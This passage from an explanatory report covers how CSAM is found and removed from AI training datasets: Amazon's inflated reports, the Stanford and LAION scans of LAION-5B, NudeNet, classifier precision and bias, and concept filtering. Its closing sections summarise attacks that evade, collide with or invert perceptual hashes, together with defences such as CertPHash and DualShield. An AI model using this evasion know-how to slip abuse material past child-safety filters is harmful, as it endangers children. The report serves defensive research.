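Pfefferkorn blames both organisations, arguing that Amazon could have explained in a few sentences that the reports came from a loose scan of training data. NCMEC, in her view, could have changed its form or questioned Amazon more closely when the number of reports jumped from the 30,759 that Amazon's AI division filed in all of 2024. NCMEC replied that it was modernising the form but that companies decide what to put in their reports.

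According to NCMEC, an Amazon representative said the company lacked the information because its systems were designed not to collect or retain details of the content or the user. But by April 2026 Amazon had reviewed the flagged items and given NCMEC the web addresses it had for the confirmed ones, so at least some of the missing information must have been recoverable.

The episode also distorted official statistics. NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops*, published in March 2026, counted more than 1.5 million reports linked to generative AI in 2025, including 1.1 million from Amazon. By August, NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* page put the 2025 total at "more than 400,000". The page does not explain the change, but the difference is about the number of reports Amazon made.

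Both versions include more than 12,000 reports of CSAM in training data from companies other than Amazon. In January, Fallon McNulty, who runs the CyberTipline, had told Bloomberg that Amazon's peers sent AI-related reports only in "really, really small volumes". Twelve thousand is small compared with 1.1 million, but it is still a substantial number. The figure relies on the companies' own descriptions of what they found, so it is not a count of confirmed images.

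According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley’s Big Tech Investigation Yields Child Safety Results*, Amazon now has a person review each detection before reporting it, and its reports include the file, the file's name and its source address. Amazon says new filters have substantially reduced the false positive rate, but it has not published the new rate.

Reviewing a million flags at ten seconds each would take about 3,000 hours, which Amazon could easily manage but a small laboratory would find hard. To reduce this work, a developer could use two thresholds, deleting every image within the looser one and sending only the closest matches to a reviewer. This would keep the training set clean without sending NCMEC too many reports, although some true copies among the more distant matches would be deleted without being reported.

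### Stanford's search of LAION-5B

LAION-5B is a list of about 5.85 billion links to images on the public web, with captions and other data about each image. LAION, a German non-profit, compiled it from a web crawl, and early versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion were trained on parts of it. LAION does not distribute the images, so anyone who wants to train on them has to download them from the original sites.

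In late 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory searched the dataset for CSAM using perceptual hashes, cryptographic hashes, a search for similar images and machine-learning classifiers (Thiel 2023, *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*). US researchers may not legally seek out or hold such images, so Thiel submitted links to a PhotoDNA service run by Microsoft, which fetched each image and checked it against known CSAM.

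Speed was another constraint. Thiel recalled in an interview with Hendrix (2023), *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data*, that the service accepted five queries a second by default. Checking every link at that rate would have taken 37 years, so Thiel had to choose which links to check, and refined the choice in stages.

1. LAION's own classifier had given every image a score for how likely it was to be unsafe for work. Thiel sent links to the images with the highest scores to PhotoDNA.
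2. Thiel passed the matches to C3P, whose analysts may lawfully view the images. They rejected false matches and set aside pictures in which they could not judge a person's age.
3. The dataset came with embeddings. Thiel used those of the confirmed images to find similar entries, which gave hundreds of thousands of new candidates to send to PhotoDNA.
4. Images that PhotoDNA did not match went through a Thorn classifier designed to recognise abuse images that are on no list. C3P checked the highest-scoring ones.
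5. Thiel compared the exact hashes stored with the dataset against a list from NCMEC.

C3P's check helped keep false matches out of both the final count and the later similarity search. To use Thiel's example, if PhotoDNA had wrongly matched a photograph of a toaster and nobody had caught the error, the similarity search would have returned more toasters. The exact-hash comparison could find an image even if its link no longer worked.

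*Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse* (404 Media, 2023) reports that the search found 3,226 suspected entries and that outside bodies validated 1,008 of them. That is 31%, but it is not the precision of the search, because C3P confirmed matches "where possible" (Stanford Internet Observatory, *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*) and could not check images that had gone offline. Some of the 2,218 unvalidated entries were probably correct matches, and others may have been false.

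The total could also be much higher than 3,226. In the paper, Thiel calls this count "a significant undercount" (quoted by 404 Media) because hash lists are incomplete, images had disappeared from the web, the researchers lacked LAION's original copies, and the classifier for unsafe images was not very accurate.

About 30% of the links that Thiel checked were dead. If abuse images had vanished at the same rate as others, the full number would be about 1.43 times (1/0.7) what the search could find. Thiel therefore gave a range of 30% to 50% more, but thought that abuse images would probably disappear faster than others. Thiel's gut feeling, which no measurement supports, was that the full number was two to five times the number found.

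The choice of links also limits what the study can show about how abuse images are distributed across unsafe scores. Thiel observed that most of the images found had scores above 90%, but the search started with the highest-scoring images, so it was bound to find many in that range. The similarity search and the exact hashes could reach images with lower scores, but PhotoDNA never checked most of the dataset.

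### The clean-up of 2024

LAION withdrew the dataset as soon as the study became public, and released a revised version, Re-LAION-5B, in August 2024. In March 2023 it had computed cryptographic hashes of the images to guard against anyone swapping the picture behind a link. LAION (2024) compared these stored hashes with lists from the IWF, C3P and Thiel, so it did not have to open any suspect links. To run a perceptual hash over the whole collection, it would have had to download billions of images again, some of them illegal.

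| Supplier of the list | Hashes supplied | Links matched |
|---|---|---|
| IWF | 2.2 million | 18 |
| C3P | 14 million | 1,129 |
| Stanford | 3,114 | 1,714 |
| All lists, counting each link once | about 16.2 million | 2,236 |

LAION's announcement emphasises the 16.2 million hashes from the IWF and C3P. But at least 1,089 of the 2,236 links, nearly half, matched only Stanford's list, which was about five thousand times shorter.

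LAION does not explain why the big lists missed these links, but the way Stanford compiled its list suggests several reasons. PhotoDNA would have recognised resized and recompressed copies whose exact hashes were on no list. Thiel also had hashes from NCMEC, whose list LAION does not mention using. Some links may have led to newly identified images, and others to images that Stanford wrongly suspected. A clean-up that relied on the IWF's and C3P's exact hashes would have left all 1,089 links in the dataset.

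### LAION's upper bound

LAION describes 2,236 as a "strict upper bound" on the number of links to potential CSAM known to the IWF and C3P in July 2024. Elsewhere in the announcement, it makes the stronger claim that this figure refutes claims that the original dataset contained many thousands of such links.

The argument depends on many of the matched links being dead by 2024, which is probably true because the IWF and C3P work to have abuse images taken down. LAION estimates that 1,228 of the 2,236 matched links were dead by subtracting the 1,008 entries that Stanford validated. This estimate would be correct only if Stanford had tested all 2,236 links and validated every live one, but Stanford tested only a selection. LAION is still probably right that a substantial share were dead.

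But LAION's search used exact hashes, so it could not have found a resized or recompressed copy of a known abuse image unless that copy's own hash was also listed. The count of 2,236 therefore includes dead links and leaves out live links to unlisted copies, and LAION had no data on how many there were of either. If, for example, half of the matched links were dead and exact matching found only a third of the live links to known images, the dataset would have contained 3,354 such live links, 50% more than the supposed maximum.

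At least 1,400 of Stanford's 3,114 hashes matched nothing in LAION's records, and LAION gives no reason. The files might have changed since 2023, or LAION might have had no stored hash for them. If those hashes belonged to images that Stanford reached through LAION-5B's links, the figure of 2,236 omits them too.

The fact that links have died also matters less than LAION's argument implies. A developer who downloaded the images in 2022 has whatever was online then, and a model trained on them has already learned from it. Images that have since gone offline still count for anyone judging what went into early versions of Stable Diffusion. The figure of 2,236 can be an upper limit only on the number of live links to files identical to listed ones.

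For the main research version, LAION used hashes and also removed every entry that had both an unsafe score above 0.95 and suspicious words in its caption. This filter took out about 65 million entries, probably including some altered copies of listed images, but an altered copy with an innocent caption would have stayed.

The 0.95 cut-off is also doubtful. LAION says this was the lowest score among the matches it had identified, but according to its own log, Thiel supplied hashes for 92 samples that scored below 0.95. A stricter version, "research-safe", lowers the cut-off to 0.45 and removes about 176 million entries, which makes it the safer choice for a developer who doesn't need explicit images.

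### Removal by difference file

If the only links removed from a published list are those that led to abuse images, anyone with the old version could compare the two and use the missing links to find the images. Thiel began the Stanford project expecting to find and delete the links, but by the end thought the datasets needed more drastic changes, partly because their public revision history would record every deletion.

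LAION responded by removing the 2,236 links along with tens of millions of others. In the main research version, about one in 29,000 removed entries had matched a hash. LAION therefore considers it safe for people to compare the old and new lists to find the removed entries.

People with old copies of LAION-5B can easily clean them by finding which entries are missing from the new list and deleting the corresponding images. They don't need their own hash list, and they don't learn which entries were illegal. The same method works for smaller datasets derived from LAION-5B. Images that LAION's search missed, such as altered copies, are still in the new list, so they stay in the old collection too. Cleaning the data also doesn't change models that developers have already trained.

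### NudeNet

NudeNet is a much smaller collection of more than 700,000 images, which researchers use to train software that detects nudity. In 2025 the Canadian Centre for Child Protection (C3P) found nearly 680 images in it that were known or suspected abuse images or other harmful material involving minors. C3P's *Child sexual abuse and exploitation images identified in dataset* describes the method as image matching combined with manual review. The analysts did not search for abuse images that C3P did not already know about, so the count may be too low.

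By then the dataset had been available on Academic Torrents, a file-sharing site for researchers, since June 2019. C3P found more than 250 academic works that cited it, used it or used a classifier trained on it. Of the 50 works C3P examined more closely, 13 had used the images themselves and 29 had used the classifier or model. The site received a removal notice, and the images C3P identified are no longer available there, but their removal does not affect copies that researchers had already downloaded.

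The dataset was small enough to scan quickly. Even at the five queries a second available to Stanford, checking 700,000 images with PhotoDNA would take less than two days. The dataset's distributors and users could have asked a body such as C3P for a scan at any time in those six years.

C3P's count included about one in 1,000 NudeNet images, while LAION's included one in 2.6 million LAION-5B links. These rates can't show whose makers were more careless, because the datasets' sources and the counting methods differed. NudeNet's sources included adult websites, where abuse images are more likely to turn up than in a general web crawl. C3P also had access to the images themselves and could use analysts as well as software, and its count includes harmful material that a narrower definition would leave out.

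### How the method changes the count

| Scan | Material checked | Source of known hashes | Kind of match | Human review | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, 2025 | Billions of web images and videos | Not disclosed | Hash match with a loose threshold | After reporting | 4,376 confirmed of 1,098,047 flagged |
| Stanford, 2023 | Selected LAION-5B links and stored hashes | PhotoDNA service and NCMEC | Perceptual and exact | By C3P where possible | 1,008 validated of 3,226 suspected |
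| LAION, 2024 | Stored hashes for LAION-5B | IWF, C3P and Stanford | Exact | None | 2,236 links removed |
| C3P, 2025 | More than 700,000 NudeNet images | C3P | Image matching, type not given | By C3P | Nearly 680 known or suspected |

Human review changed Amazon's count by a factor of 251, but it matters less for an exact-hash search, where an error would usually have to come from the hash list. NCMEC says its analysts review an image at least three times before sharing its hash. LAION could therefore delete its matches without viewing them, with little risk of losing harmless data.

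The choice of hash list greatly affected the number of matches, even with the same hash type and images. C3P's list was about six times as long as the IWF's but matched 63 times as many links. The selection of hashes from a single list also mattered. LAION first received 1.5 million hashes from the IWF and found 11 matches. It then requested a wider selection of 2.2 million and found six more, plus one match to a listed web address.

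The best time to scan is while the developer is collecting the images, because the files are at hand and any hash function can run on them. Even then, PhotoDNA misses some altered copies, and every list of known images is incomplete. Thiel was therefore too optimistic in telling Hendrix that LAION could have filtered out 100% of known CSAM during collection with help from a child-safety organisation. But a scan at that stage could have used perceptual hashes on every image, including those that were offline by the time Stanford looked.

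A low count from a late, exact-hash scan is weak evidence that a dataset is clean. If LAION had stopped after its first search with the IWF's hashes, it would have removed 11 links, even though Stanford had already validated 1,008 in the same dataset.

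## Covering banned images that are on no list

A hash list contains only images that someone has already found, judged and fingerprinted. Even a perfect hash function, run on every image in a training set, would miss any abuse image that no analyst has seen. To find these images, developers add classifiers, which estimate from an image's content whether it belongs to a banned category, and human reviewers, who check the flagged images. Until November 2026, no maker of a CSAM classifier had published a model card, the standard document describing how a model was built and how well it performs.

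### Why a looser threshold does not help

Loosening the threshold lets a hash function find more heavily altered copies of listed images, but it does little to find new abuse images. A new image won't necessarily share a listed image's pattern of light and dark, so a looser threshold adds far more harmless pictures than new abuse images. Searching for neighbours of confirmed images, as Thiel did in LAION-5B, can turn up new candidates, but a person or another system then has to judge whether they are abuse images.

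An image stops being novel once a specialist body confirms it and adds its hash to a list. A developer who keeps the hashes of the training images can therefore check them against the lists again as the lists grow, and remove any new matches before training the next model.

Some novel material consists of new photographs. *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026), from ROOST, a non-profit that builds free safety software, lists sextortion and sadistic online exploitation alongside generative AI as sources of new abuse images.

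### The growth in AI-generated material

AI widens the gap because every generated picture is new, so it cannot be on a list until it has started to circulate and analysts have confirmed it. According to the IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (2026), the charity's analysts assessed 8,029 AI-generated images and videos in 2025 as showing realistic child sexual abuse. Of these, 3,443 were videos, compared with 13 in 2024.

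The number of still images is also rising. The IWF identified 6,310 AI-generated images in the first half of 2026, 40% more than the 4,512 it found in the whole of 2025, as Pandey (2026), in *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%*, reports. If the second half of the year matches the first, the 2026 total will be about 2.8 times that of 2025. (The 8,029 is not a fair comparison for the 2026 figure, because it includes videos.)

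ROOST points out that figures from the IWF, NCMEC and other hotlines reflect what people detect and report, so these counts do not measure how much AI-generated material exists. The IWF says that AI-generated material is still a comparatively small part of the CSAM its analysts deal with, so hash lists are not obsolete. But LAION-5B was compiled before the IWF saw its first AI-generated abuse images in spring 2023. A web crawl made today probably contains more material that no list covers, and scans of LAION-5B are a poor guide to how much.

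Hash lists can also cover AI-generated images. OpenAI's developer guide *Build with child safety in mind* mentions that NCMEC offers a list of them. Such a list keeps a confirmed image from reappearing but cannot detect newly generated ones.

In November 2026 Ofcom extended its hash-matching rules to more sites, including pornography services, according to the IWF's *Ofcom tightens rules on child sexual abuse imagery*. This could help AI developers indirectly, because crawlers can collect fewer known images when such sites block more of them. Adult websites were among the sources of NudeNet, for example. But novel images would still pass both the website's hash check and the developer's own.

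### Classifiers and reviewers

A developer builds a classifier by training a neural network on pictures that specialists have labelled as abusive or not. The network learns features that separate the two groups and scores each new picture. As with matching, the operator chooses a threshold. A lower threshold finds more abuse images but also flags more harmless ones.

A hash match is evidence that a picture is a copy of one a specialist has already judged. A high classifier score is only an estimate, and the picture may never have been reviewed, so a person has to judge it before anyone can treat it as confirmed. Google's Content Safety API, which is free for approved organisations, works this way. WeProtect Global Alliance's *A vital new resource in the fight against child sexual abuse material* describes the API as a way to decide which unknown images reviewers should look at first, and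 presents new guidelines to help reviewers decide consistently.

Thorn (2025) advises AI developers to match files against verified hash lists, use a classifier to flag suspected CSAM for review, remove harmful content from the training data and report any CSAM. By September 2025, OpenAI was checking users' uploads with both hash matching for known images and Thorn's classifier for possible new ones, and its experts reviewed flagged content, according to OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025). The document says the company also removes abuse material from its training data, but doesn't say whether it uses a classifier to find it.

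Review is an obstacle for small developers because they need trained people, a secure place to look at the images, a record of each decision and a way to report to NCMEC. ROOST says that providers of free classifiers for novel CSAM, including OpenAI, approve only organisations that can both review and report. ROOST's free tool, Coop, provides the software for both, but the organisation still has to supply the reviewers.

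### OpenAI's November 2026 classifier

OpenAI released its own image classifier for CSAM on 16 November 2026, free to organisations that it vets. OpenAI trained and evaluated it with help from NCMEC, which provided access to controlled data from past cases. Besides a general score, the classifier gives a separate signal for whether suspected CSAM may be AI-generated. OpenAI describes it as the first widely available classifier to do so, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026).

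In a test on user-uploaded images, OpenAI estimated that the new classifier would flag 48% fewer images than its existing tool while finding roughly the same number of abusive ones. It also reported that flagged images were about twice as likely to contain abuse. The second result follows from the first, because finding the same number of abusive images with 52% as many flags raises precision by a factor of 1/0.52, or 1.92.

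With this improvement, reviewers would look at about half as many flagged images for each abusive one they confirm. But the comparison doesn't include either tool's precision. If 10% of the old tool's flags were correct, about 19% of the new tool's would be, and if 40% were correct, about 77% would be. The comparison also doesn't show an improvement in recall, since the new classifier finds about as many abuse images as the old tool and therefore misses about as many.

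Three companies that tried the classifier early reported results of their own, which Newsroom America lists.

| Company | Result | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| fal | Reviewers confirmed 72% of high-confidence flags as novel CSAM | Precision for the highest scores only |
| invideo AI | One in four flagged cases led to a ban | How often the company acted on a flag |
| SafetyKit | The classifier detected 90% of cases involving drawings or animations that sexualise children | Recall for one kind of image |

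The 72% and one-in-four figures do not conflict, because one counts only the classifier's most confident flags and the other depends on when a company decides to ban someone. fal's result is the most useful for judging the classifier on unlisted images, because its reviewers counted novel material. The result leaves out novel images that scored lower or that the classifier did not flag.

Any test of such a classifier also depends on keeping copies of its training images out of the test data. If the test includes a cropped version of a training image, the classifier may recognise that image rather than classify it by its content. The measured recall would then partly reflect known material, which a hash list can already find. OpenAI (2026) includes a section on deduplication in the model card. When a test is meant to measure performance on novel images, the deduplication method matters as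 much as the number of test images, because an exact hash would miss every resized copy and a perceptual hash would miss many cropped ones.

Even after careful deduplication, a test image may not be fully new to the classifier, because two photographs taken on the same occasion can show the same room and person without being copies of each other. A stricter test would keep all the images from one case together, in either the training data or the test data.

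### Precision when the target is rare

None of these results comes from a training set, where abuse images are likely to be much rarer than on a service that people try to misuse. As with hash matching, that rarity lowers precision. If *p* is the share of images that are abusive, *R* the recall and *F* the share of harmless images that the classifier wrongly flags, then

precision = *pR* / [*pR* + (1 − *p*)*F*].

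Suppose a classifier finds 80% of abuse images and wrongly flags one harmless image in 1,000. The table shows the results for two hypothetical collections that each contain 1,000 abuse images.

| | Uploads to a service | Training set |
|---|---|---|
| Images checked | 1 million | 1 billion |
| Abuse images found | 800 | 800 |
| Harmless images flagged | about 1,000 | about 1 million |
| Precision | 44% | 0.08% |

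A reviewer confirms nearly half of the flagged images in the first collection, but only about one in 1,250 in the second. To reach 50% precision in the second collection, the classifier could wrongly flag only one in 1.25 million harmless images. ROOST notes that OpenAI's model card explains why precision can differ greatly between a prepared test and real traffic.

If OpenAI's 48% reduction held in the second collection, it would remove about 480,000 flags and, at ten seconds per flag, save more than 1,300 hours of review. Precision would still be only about 0.15%.

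A developer who only wants to clean the data could skip the review and delete everything the classifier flags, which in the example would remove a tenth of a percent of the training set. But a CSAM classifier probably makes more mistakes on ordinary pictures of children, or on legal pictures of young adults, than on landscapes, so a disproportionate share of these harmless images would be deleted. Unreviewed flags are also no basis for reports to NCMEC or for public counts, as Amazon's scan showed.

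### Who the classifier misses

*OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* (Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues, 2026) reports that the main signal from OpenAI's classifier caught about 61.3% of the abuse images tagged as showing Black people, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups reported in the model card. The classifier therefore missed about 38.7% of the abuse images of Black children, 2.5 to 4 times the rate for the other groups.

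Average recall would largely hide this difference. If a tenth of the test images came from the group with 61.3% recall and recall on the rest was 88%, overall recall would still be 85%. A developer who relied on that average would leave a disproportionate number of images of Black children in the training data.

Rodriguez and colleagues caution that the finding applies to real use of the classifier only if the test images resemble the images it processes there. The racial tags are estimates, and US racial categories do not measure physical appearance. Rodriguez and colleagues expect OpenAI to investigate the cause and demonstrate an improvement. They think classifiers built on other collections, such as the British police's Child Abuse Image Database, would probably perform differently.

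ROOST also reports in the card that the classifier is weaker on images of the youngest children and that OpenAI has not tested it on video. The lack of video testing matters more than it would have two years ago, because the IWF's count of AI-generated videos has jumped from 13 to 3,443. Developers who train video models cannot assume that a classifier tested on still images will work equally well on video frames, which may be blurred or show only part of a scene.

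Rodriguez and colleagues nevertheless welcome the card. It gives users the information they need to set thresholds and plan human review, and it reveals a serious weakness. Other makers of CSAM classifiers publish no model cards, so nobody can tell whether OpenAI's classifier is better or worse than theirs. The lack of a published racial gap is therefore not a good reason to choose a rival product.

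This assessment is not fully independent. One of its writers, Camille François, works at ROOST, which was OpenAI's launch partner for the classifier. BOOM's *Google, OpenAI, and Allies Team Up to Tackle CSAM Using AI Technology* reports that OpenAI also helped found ROOST. The racial figures, too, come from OpenAI. But Rodriguez and colleagues highlighted the card's least flattering result, and both they and ROOST want more than self-reporting. ROOST has begun its own research into the accuracy of CSAM detection tools, and OpenAI calls for shared, independent benchmarks in its card.

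### Removing every image of a child

An image generator can combine subjects it learned from separate pictures, so removing CSAM alone may not prevent it from producing such material. The child-safety organisation Thorn and the non-profit All Tech Is Human therefore recommend, among other measures, removing images of children from any dataset that also contains adult sexual content. OpenAI, Google and Meta are among the companies that have pledged to follow their recommendations.

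In *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025) tested whether filtering images of children out of training data prevents a model from generating such material. They first compared more than 20 automated ways of detecting children from the pictures, the captions or both. They counted any depiction of a person under 18, including drawings and images that show only part of the body. The best method found 94% of the images with children. In a training set of a billion images where one in 20 shows a child, it would miss 3 million of them. The most accurate methods were also expensive to run.

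They then trained image generators on filtered and unfiltered data and measured how well each could produce a harmless stand-in subject, a child wearing glasses. Filtering made this only slightly harder. They concluded that current filters give limited protection when a company keeps control of its model, and none when it releases the model's weights publicly. Even a perfect filter would not be enough for released models.

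The filter also made the models worse at drawing related subjects such as playgrounds. When prompted with the word "mother", they drew noticeably older women (Koltermann, 2026, *Dataset Filtering Provides Only Limited Protection Against CSAM Generation in Text-to-Image Models*).

The main weakness of the evidence is that it relies on a stand-in. Creţu and colleagues could not ethically or legally test for CSAM itself, and a child wearing glasses is a much more ordinary subject, so the difficulty they measured may not apply to CSAM. They also used an older type of image generator. Neither limitation affects the detection result, which came from directly counting the children that each method found.

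The study does not settle whether a different filter would do better. Creţu and colleagues chose to remove pictures of children because that category is easier to define than sexually explicit conduct. A developer could instead remove sexual content, as LAION's "research-safe" version partly does, and keep ordinary pictures of children. The developers of one earlier image generator left out pictures with high scores for unsafe content, but other researchers later showed that it could still produce explicit images. Another team removed all pictures of people from its training data and could not get the model to draw any, but few developers would accept that loss.

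## Judging resistance to deliberate manipulation

The error rates measured so far for PhotoDNA, PDQ and the embedding models come from pictures that nobody had altered to fool these tools. Laboratory tests show that an attacker can make them fail far more often. Researchers have built defences, but the best results depend on conditions that many training-set scans don't meet.

### Evasion, engineered matches and leakage

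In an evasion attack, an attacker alters an image slightly so that a tool no longer matches it to the original. *Using Perceptual Hashing for Targeted Content Scanning* (2023) describes successful attacks on NeuralHash, pHash, PDQ and two simpler functions. Sun, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Double Down on Defense*, tested eight hash functions based on neural networks. Evasion worked in 98.6% of attempts when the attacker knew the design, and in 20.6% when the attacker could only submit images and see how closely they matched.

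An engineered collision is a harmless image that someone has deliberately altered so that its hash matches a listed image's. Prokos, Fendley and colleagues produced such matches efficiently for both PhotoDNA and PDQ in *Squint Hard Enough*, and Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues did so for NeuralHash in *Learning to Break Deep Perceptual Hashing* (2021). In a later test on small photographs, attackers who knew the design succeeded about 90% of the time against an undefended network trained to imitate PhotoDNA.

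Hashes can also leak information about their source images. In *Perceptual Hash Inversion Attacks on Image-Based Sexual Abuse Removal Tools*, Hawkes, Weinert and colleagues (2024) used generative AI on a low budget to turn hashes back into approximate pictures. According to Royal Holloway's *research reveals image based sexual abuse removal tools are vulnerable*, this worked for all four functions they examined, including PDQ and NeuralHash, whose designs outsiders can study. Ofcom notes that such attacks cannot recover the whole original and may produce an unrelated image.

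Madden et al. (2024), in *Robustness of Practical Perceptual Hashing Algorithms to Hash-Evasion and Hash-Inversion Attacks*, by contrast, found PhotoDNA, PDQ and NeuralHash significantly robust to both evasion and reconstruction, partly because of random variation in the hashes. The studies may disagree partly because they allow different amounts of visible damage to the image. Larger alterations succeed more often but spoil the picture.

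The remedy for leakage is mostly careful handling of the hashes, while evasion and collisions need changes to the matching itself. A developer who stores hashes from removal requests should protect them as sensitive data, and Ofcom warns that hashes of personal data may themselves be personal data. Hawkes and colleagues recommend secure matching, which compares hashes without exposing them.

### Training a function to resist attack

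*CertPHash* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trained neural networks to imitate existing hash functions while resisting manipulation. During training, software calculates how far an image's hash could move if every colour value changed by up to a fixed limit. The training penalises large movements and different images whose hashes could come too close together. If the largest possible movement stays within the matching threshold, the image is certified, meaning that no alteration within the limit can break the match.

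The table shows results on photographs with changes limited to 8 steps on the usual 255-step colour scale. The middle column shows a common alternative, which trains the network on attacked images.

| | No defence | Training on attacked images | Certified training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images certified against evasion | 0% | 0.01% | 100% |
| Evasion attempts that succeeded | 89.2% | 68.8% | 1.0% |
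| Collision attempts that succeeded | 89.8% | 21.7% | 18.7% |
| Total training time | 1.2 hours | 6.5 hours | 5.9 hours |

The gain against evasion is very large and justifies the extra training time, since a developer might use the function for years. Hashing and matching take no longer than with an unprotected network of the same kind. The defence against collisions is much weaker, since nearly one attempt in five still worked. Yang and colleagues certified about 95% of images against collisions, but only on handwritten digits 28 pixels wide, because the calculation was too demanding for larger networks. Even their photographs were 64 pixels wide.

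Other researchers later found a serious cost in the version that imitates PDQ. Jiang, Sun and colleagues, in *RD-PHash*, measured the entropy of its bits, which is 1 for a bit that splits images evenly and 0 for a bit that never changes. For a bit that equals 1 in a share *p* of images, the entropy is

H = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*).

The average entropy per bit was 1.00 for ordinary PDQ, but 0.50 and 0.43 for the certified versions. If every bit were equally skewed, an entropy of 0.50 would mean that each bit took its more common value in 89% of images. Two unrelated images would then differ in about 50 of 256 bits, compared with 128 for ordinary PDQ. At 0.43, they would differ in about 41.

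A loose matching threshold can make evasion scores meaningless. Sun and colleagues counted two images as a match when up to 20% of their hash bits differed, or 51 out of 256. At that threshold, the certified version of PDQ matched all 2,000 pairs of unrelated images. A function that matches everything is impossible to evade, so its excellent scores for resisting evasion tell us nothing useful. A stricter threshold would reduce the false matches but make evasion easier.

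Yang and colleagues reported an average AUROC of 0.98 across ordinary edits, compared with 0.93 for PhotoDNA and 0.92 for PDQ. But AUROC only measures whether true copies tend to score closer than unrelated images, so it can be high even when a particular threshold accepts both. Anyone choosing a hardened function should therefore ask for its false-match rate at the threshold where its makers measured its resistance.

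Jiang and colleagues propose a simpler repair for pHash and PDQ. In both functions, a few wave weights are large, but most are close to the cut-off that decides each bit, so small changes can flip many bits. The repair mixes the weights in fixed proportions before the software records the bits, which spreads their strength more evenly while keeping the sum of their squares the same. For example, one such mixture turns 10 and 0.2 into about 7.2 and 6.9. If the cut-off is zero, the second bit is now much harder to flip.

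With this defense, attacks flipped up to 71% fewer bits, and entropy stayed at 0.97 or above. The defense needs no training and fewer than ten lines of code, but it provides no certified guarantee of robustness. Jiang and colleagues counted flipped bits on 400 images, so the 71% does not measure a reduction in successful evasions.

Neither the repaired hashes nor the certified ones can directly replace the hashes on existing lists, so adopting either would mean rebuilding those lists.

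### A defence that needs no retraining

DualShield, a defence by Sun and colleagues, keeps the existing hash function but changes how the software uses it. In a process called smoothing, the software adds random noise to both images at matching time, compares them many times and takes the majority result. The owner of an image can also make small, calculated changes to it before publication, so that later copies are harder to push past the threshold.

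Together, the two measures cut successful evasion from 98.6% to 11.8% when the attacker knew the design and the defence, and from 20.6% to 1.3% when the attacker did not. The benefits and drawbacks varied widely between functions.

| Function | Evasion, design known | Evasion, design unknown | Ordinary edits missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSCD | 100% → 3.3% | 73.1% → 5.9% | 0.5% → 23.6% |
| NeuralHash | 100% → 20.6% | 35.2% → 4.4% | 0.0% → 7.7% |
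| SimDINO | 100% → 43.7% | 16.6% → 0.0% | 0.1% → 8.9% |
| DINOHash | 100% → 14.0% | 15.6% → 0.0% | 0.5% → 2.8% |

The averages make the defence look slightly better than it is, because they include the certified PDQ version that matched everything and a certified PhotoDNA version that matched nearly 6% of unrelated pairs. Without these two, the defended averages are 15.8% and 1.7%. Sun and colleagues did not test PhotoDNA or PDQ themselves.

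The defended version of SSCD, the copy detector that many dataset builders use, missed nearly a quarter of ordinary edited copies, mainly cropped and rotated ones, even with the mildest edits in the test. A developer who mainly needs to catch ordinary repeats would end up with a worse filter. Some images also changed visibly when their owners' software prepared them for publication, although Sun and colleagues call the changes imperceptible.

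Most of the benefit is also unavailable to CSAM scanning, because nobody can prepare abuse images before offenders share them. That leaves only smoothing, which on its own reduced evasion to 43.8% when the attacker knew the design and 18.0% when the attacker did not. Smoothing also requires adding noise to the original image, which a developer with only a hash list does not have. The list's keeper could perhaps supply hashes of many noisy copies, but Sun and colleagues did not test this. Their method suits photographers, picture agencies and platforms, who control an image before it spreads.

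DualShield also provides a certificate, with a guaranteed radius of

R = σ Φ⁻¹(*p*),

where σ is the strength of the noise, *p* is a cautious estimate of how often the noisy comparisons agree, and Φ⁻¹ converts that share into standard deviations. Sun and colleagues used 5,000 comparisons per pair for this estimate. If all of them agree, *p* is 0.9986 and Φ⁻¹(*p*) is 2.993, so with noise of 0.1 the radius is 0.2993. Seven of the eight functions averaged exactly that. The near-identical certificates therefore reflect the number of comparisons, and do not mean that the functions are equally strong.

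The guarantee is also very narrow. In the test images, a radius of 0.2993 covers a change of one step in fewer than 1% of the colour values, whereas Yang and colleagues' certificate covers a change of 8 steps in all of them. The smallest attacks Sun and colleagues tried were more than 130 times the guaranteed radius. The measured drop in successful attacks is better evidence for DualShield than its certificate, though a future attack could do better than those tested.

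The low collision rates also warrant caution. Most functions produced no false matches among 2,000 unrelated pairs, but this shows only that their false-match rates are probably below about one in 670. A web-scale scan needs a rate millions of times lower.

### Several matchers and human review

A developer can also run two or more different functions and remove an image if any of them matches. If an attacker evades each of two functions 20% of the time, both will miss 4% of the altered images if their failures are independent, but 20% if the same alterations defeat both. Sun and colleagues cite earlier attacks that carried over from one hash system to another, so the benefit will usually be smaller than it would be with independent failures.

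The functions should therefore differ in design. pHash and PDQ both use the discrete cosine transform, so pairing either with a neural network is likely to help more than pairing them with each other. A developer could also run SSCD both with and without DualShield, since the undefended version catches cropped copies that the defended one misses. Each extra function adds its own false matches, but the total cannot exceed the sum of each function's false matches.

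Requiring two hash functions to agree makes engineered collisions harder but evasion easier, because an evader needs to defeat only one of them. A sensible compromise is to delete an image if either function matches it, but to require agreement or human review before reporting anyone or adding an image to a list.

Human review is a strong defence against engineered collisions because the picture still looks harmless to a person, although an attacker could produce enough false matches to overwhelm the reviewers. Human review does nothing against evasion, since reviewers never see an image that no tool flags. A content classifier can send them some of the images that the hash functions missed.

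### The limits of secrecy

Many attacks require a copy of the hash function, or at least one listed hash or its image. Ofcom therefore considers secrecy a useful protection, and the gap between 98.6% and 20.6% in Sun and colleagues' tests suggests that it can help a lot. But the benefit varies by function. Attackers who did not know SSCD's design still evaded it 73.1% of the time, and SSCD is publicly available anyway.

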